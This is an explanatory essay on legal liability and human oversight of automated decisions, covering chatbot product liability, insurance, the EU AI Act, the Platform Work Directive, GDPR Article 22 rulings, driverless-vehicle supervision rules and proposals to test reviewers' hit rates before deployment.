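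It is less certain that bad advice makes a chatbot defective, and courts have yet to settle the point. In *VI v Krone* (2021), the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. Under the new directive, information is likewise not a product. The software company could argue that its chatbot, like the newspaper, only supplied wrong information. The customer could reply that the chatbot generated a personal answer to her question and that its failure to recognise a dangerous drug combination was a fault in the software. The customer's argument seems better because, unlike the newspaper, a pharmacy chatbot that gives dangerous answers about medicines is not working as it should.

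Claims against the monitor, the call-centre company or a deployer that isn't a manufacturer still depend mainly on national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The proposal excluded harm from human decisions in which AI had only given advice, so it would have helped the pharmacy customer more than a patient whose insurer's doctor signed a software-generated denial.

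### Indemnities and insurance

Contracts can shift the final cost to a company that did little to cause the harm. Tschider notes that AI companies limit their liability when they license products to other businesses, and may require those businesses to indemnify them (cover their losses if someone sues). American courts rarely strike down well-drafted liability limits.

If the pharmacy chain pays the customer $500,000 and its contract caps the software company's liability at one year's fees of $80,000, the chain must find the other $420,000 elsewhere. If the call-centre company agreed to indemnify the chain, it bears that cost, even if the chain paid too little per chat for the call-centre company to make a profit with fewer than 40 chats per monitor. Negotiators should therefore settle the price, the number of chats per monitor and the indemnity together.

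The customer didn't sign these contracts, so they don't limit what she can claim. Terms she accepted on the pharmacy's website might limit it, depending on the country. Under English law, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and the EU directive bars manufacturers from using contracts to limit their liability to injured people. Tschider's concern about consumer contracts applies more strongly in the United States.

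Insurance could push companies to assign fewer chats to each monitor. Htin argues that insurers in effect apply Hand's formula, because a company will pay for a precaution that costs less than it saves in premiums. Insurers also see claims from many companies, so they could notice if accidents become more common once monitors handle more than a certain number of chats. This works only if insurers cover the risk and ask how many chats each monitor handles. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI in general liability policies. A call-centre company whose policy includes such a clause may have no insurance to cover the pharmacy chain's losses, which it has promised to pay.

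## What must organisations give their monitors under the law?

A few laws require organisations to prepare their monitors before anything goes wrong. Most of these laws call for training and authority, and hardly any mention workload. Courts usually examine a monitor's working conditions only after something has gone wrong.

Suppose a bank's software assesses 2,400 loan applications a day, and four employees have to confirm the results. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, each employee has 600 applications to check, which allows 45 seconds per application. If reading a file properly takes five minutes, the bank needs 27 people instead of four. It is hard to say whether any law obliges it to hire the other 23.

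### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses creditworthiness, sorts job applications or decides on public benefits. The bank's software would qualify, but an ordinary customer-service chatbot or coding agent usually wouldn't. The Act also leaves most rules on vehicles to other EU laws. Its oversight rules therefore don't cover many of the people who oversee the most systems.

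Article 14 mainly concerns the developer, who must build the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it runs. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the design must enable monitors to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies and malfunctions, and interpret the output correctly. Monitors must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. For the bank, this could mean a warning that the software is unreliable for self-employed applicants and a button that overturns a refusal. An employee with 45 seconds per file might still not have time to use them.

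The developer must also enable monitors to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness is a weak remedy. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* knew the limits of the supplied checks and still left most of the silent defects unfixed. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that by focusing on developers, the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce. That seems right, because an inspector can check that a warning was on the screen but not what the monitor was thinking.

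Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, which include assigning oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The Act does not define "support", and a regulator could reasonably argue that it includes enough time to read a file. The bank would point to the next paragraph of Article 26, which preserves a deployer's freedom to organise its own resources.

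Deployers must also follow the developer's instructions for use, which are the most likely source of a binding workload limit. If the instructions allowed each employee at most 90 applications a day, or five minutes per application, the bank would have to comply. But a developer that sells its software as a way to save labour has little reason to set such a limit, and doing so could lose it the sale to a competitor without one.

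Article 14 sets a numerical requirement only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database. Two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration and border control where it would be disproportionate. The rule doesn't limit how many matches each person checks, so both could be checking 600 a day.

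Official guidance doesn't appear to fill the gap. The EDPS tells organisations to allow sufficient time for review and to prevent cognitive overload, but it gives no figure and says it is not interpreting the law. Spain's AI authority, AESIA, has a guideline on Article 14. There are no harmonised European standards for the high-risk requirements to make these general duties measurable, and the European Commission gave their absence as one of its reasons for proposing changes to the Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to define "effective" oversight.

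None of these duties binds the bank yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems like its loan software on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment did not change the wording on competence, training, authority and support, according to the text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Once the duties apply, a breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

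The Act also requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the bank's logs record when each employee opened and confirmed a file, an inspector could quickly find that employees spend only 45 seconds on each one.

### Platform companies

The Platform Work Directive comes closer to regulating workload, though only for companies that organise work through apps. Businesses like Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire workers, assign tasks, set pay and fire people (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). About 43 million people in the EU work this way.

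Article 10 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) requires digital labour platforms to have "sufficient human resources" to oversee automated decisions effectively. Monitors must have the competence, training and authority to override the algorithm. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing their job. A human must also make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

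Authority to override a system is of little use without that protection. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers could change a person's category. The EDPS reports that advisers had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines on when to make changes, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

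Protection from dismissal won't help if monitors share their employer's priorities. The EDPS also describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. These professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair system than from an unfair one, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

The extent of the protection is also uncertain. It clearly covers a monitor who reverses a suspension, but courts will have to decide whether it covers one dismissed for reviewing too few cases per hour. The platform would probably call this poor performance, and the monitor would reply that the job was to read the cases.

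"Sufficient" is also open to interpretation. Suppose a platform has 100,000 couriers and its software recommends suspending 2 per cent of them each month. At 20 minutes per case, the 2,000 cases take 667 hours, about a month's work for four to five full-time employees. At one minute per case, one employee could finish in a week. The directive doesn't specify which is enough, but it does make careless reviews riskier for platforms. A suspended courier is entitled to written reasons and can demand a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. The platform must also evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. Fines can reach the GDPR's upper limit of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

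EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing a day before the deadline, counted three, not including Lithuania. About ten other countries had completed consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status.

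On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*). Unions warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*), although countries can't use the directive to justify reducing protection. Until a country passes a law implementing the directive, a monitor there generally can't enforce Article 10 against a private company.

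### When does a human review count?

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies to the bank. Article 22 protects people from decisions based "solely" on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects, and refusing a loan can be such a decision. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. But if the bank's four employees count as real reviewers, the decision isn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply.

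Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, the review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The bank's employees might have the authority and competence, but they can hardly consider all the relevant data in 45 seconds.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, a bank had refused a customer a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The barristers' chambers Cloisters quotes the court's observation that a low score leads banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The law firm Bristows adds that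 the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people who have never invoked it.

After SCHUFA, a company can't assume that a human signature at the end stops a decision from counting as solely automated. But the court did not say how often a lender can follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it. The rate of agreement alone can't show this, because careful reviewers also agree with good software nearly every time. The time reviewers spend on each file, and whether they looked at information the software didn't use, are better evidence.

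Uber closed several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this review was little more than a symbolic act, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the staff had. The ruling helps anyone challenging a decision, because the company almost always holds the evidence about its reviewers.

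Britain has since loosened its version of the law. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The law firm Wiggin explains that a decision now counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. The data protection regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on this in March, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). According to a summary for employers published by Chambers, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Auditing a sample afterwards would not be enough. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

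California's privacy regulator has written a more detailed test. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as hiring, must comply with its rules by 1 January 2027. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Otherwise the business must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request, and usually let them opt out or appeal to a human. Federal law exempts much of a bank's customer data from these rules. An employer that gave each job application 45 seconds, however, would have trouble showing that anyone had analysed it.

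California's test is the clearest of the three because it describes what the reviewer has to do with each case, but like the others, it sets no minimum time or maximum number of cases. Levitina (2024) similarly argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that the two EU laws fall short on the quality of oversight.

### Supervisors of driverless vehicles

Laws on driverless vehicles have to specify who is responsible when there is no driver, but the German, British and Californian laws don't specify how many vehicles that person can handle.

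| | Who supervises | Limit on vehicles per person | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A "technical supervisor", who approves manoeuvres the vehicle proposes and can switch off its self-driving function | None | The vehicle's keeper must insure the supervisor |
| Britain | A licensed company that takes responsibility for detecting and handling problems | None in the Act | The vehicle's insurer pays victims, with no separate duty to insure the supervisor |
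| California | The manufacturer, through trained remote operators | None in the long-standing rules on driverless testing | The manufacturer must have $5 million in insurance, a bond or self-insurance |

Germany's 2021 law is the most specific of the three about the supervisor. Supervisors don't have to watch each vehicle continuously, but they must assess manoeuvres proposed by the vehicle's system and contact the passengers if the vehicle has stopped for safety. A 2022 ordinance requires supervisors to have an engineering degree or a technician's qualification, though even a well-qualified supervisor can respond to only one vehicle at a time. The law's insurance rule is more valuable to supervisors because it reduces their risk of having to pay a victim personally. Neither of the other two laws has a direct equivalent.

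Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves most of the detail to later regulations, and the government has been aiming to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Ministers could still require operators to justify their staffing before they get a licence.

China does limit how many vehicles each monitor can oversee. Under trial guidelines that its transport ministry issued in December 2023, each remote safety officer may cover at most three robotaxis. At that ratio, Waymo would need 400 people on duty, rather than the 70 it had, for the roughly 1,200 cars estimated to be moving at any one time. A fixed ratio is easy to check and hard for a company to dispute. But it doesn't account for how often the cars need help, so it can require more monitors than necessary as the software improves and may still require too few during a blackout.

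A limit on response time avoids part of this problem. California requires that emergency workers be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds. The rule sets no ratio, but a company can comply only if it has enough operators free, even when demand is high. Regulators could set similar limits for answering requests from the cars. A time limit doesn't make the answers more accurate, though. In Austin, the mistaken "No" would still have sent the car past the school bus if it had come faster.

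### Green's objection

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that laws like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that they require people to do things that research suggests they can't do reliably, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. An agency can then cite human oversight to defend a faulty algorithm that it could not otherwise defend. This gives the public a false sense of security and shifts the blame for the algorithm's failures onto frontline staff.

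Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how this can happen. Between 2016 and 2019, the welfare agency compared tax data with the incomes claimants had reported, and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under internal targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. Like Green, the EDPS worries that organisations rely on oversight to catch the errors of defective systems and put off testing the systems properly.

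Green's objection is strongest against Article 22 and the rules modelled on it. Under those rules, adding a reviewer can exempt a system from the strictest requirements, so a company has a financial reason to claim that its human review is meaningful. SCHUFA and the Uber ruling make false claims riskier, but someone has to bring a case first.

The AI Act is less exposed to the objection because a developer must also meet requirements on accuracy, data and risk management, and can't use a monitor as a substitute. Even so, Article 14 directs oversight in particular at risks that persist after those requirements have been met. The remaining failures are likely to be rare or hard to see, and people perform worst in those conditions. The Platform Work Directive handles this better. If an evaluation finds that automated decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent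 a repeat, including changing or abandoning the system if appropriate.

Green's premise is too broad if it means that people can't oversee machines at all. Taobao's workers rescued chats that the AI passed to them for technical reasons, and an outside reviewer who read Nick van Terheyden's file overturned Cigna's decision. In both cases the person had one problem to look at and the information and authority to solve it. Green proposes making organisations prove that the oversight works before they use the system. Green does not propose removing the legal requirement for a human, which would leave people like van Terheyden with nobody to appeal to.

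### Proof before deployment

Under Green's proposal, a government agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and produce evidence that the planned oversight is effective. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could not go ahead without approval.

The bank could get this evidence from a trial in which it plants wrongly assessed applications among the real ones and counts how many its employees catch. The trial has to be large enough to give a reliable hit rate. If employees caught 18 out of 20, their true hit rate could plausibly be as low as 68 per cent, whereas if they caught 90 out of 100, it would probably be at least 82 per cent. They would also have to work at the intended pace of 600 files a day, because the bank can't tell from a hit rate measured at 90 files a day how many errors they would catch at 600. Approval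 should then cover only that workload, so the bank would have to repeat the trial before doubling it.

Such trials have weaknesses. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, employees may concentrate harder when they suspect a test, and a software update can make the result obsolete. Repeated trials would also be expensive for small organisations. A trial should measure the old procedure too, so that the new system is not held to a standard the old one never met. If the bank's loan officers used to make more mistakes on their own than the software and its reviewers make together, blocking the software would harm applicants.

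None of the laws described here requires a measured hit rate. The AI Act comes closest, since a developer has to ensure before sale that people can effectively oversee the system, and future standards could define "effectively" by a trial that measures the hit rate. But for most stand-alone high-risk systems the developer assesses its own compliance, and it may not know that the bank plans to give each employee 600 files. The bank, as the deployer, is in a better position to run the trial. Under the GDPR, it already has to assess the risks of this kind of processing before it starts, and regulators could ask it to include trial results in that assessment without a new law.

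The law would also have to specify what the bank must do after a bad result. If the employees caught half of the errors at 600 files a day and nearly all at 90, the bank could hire more people. If they caught very few at either pace, like Anthropic's testers with dangerous commands, more staff wouldn't help, and the bank would have to improve the software or have people decide the applications instead.
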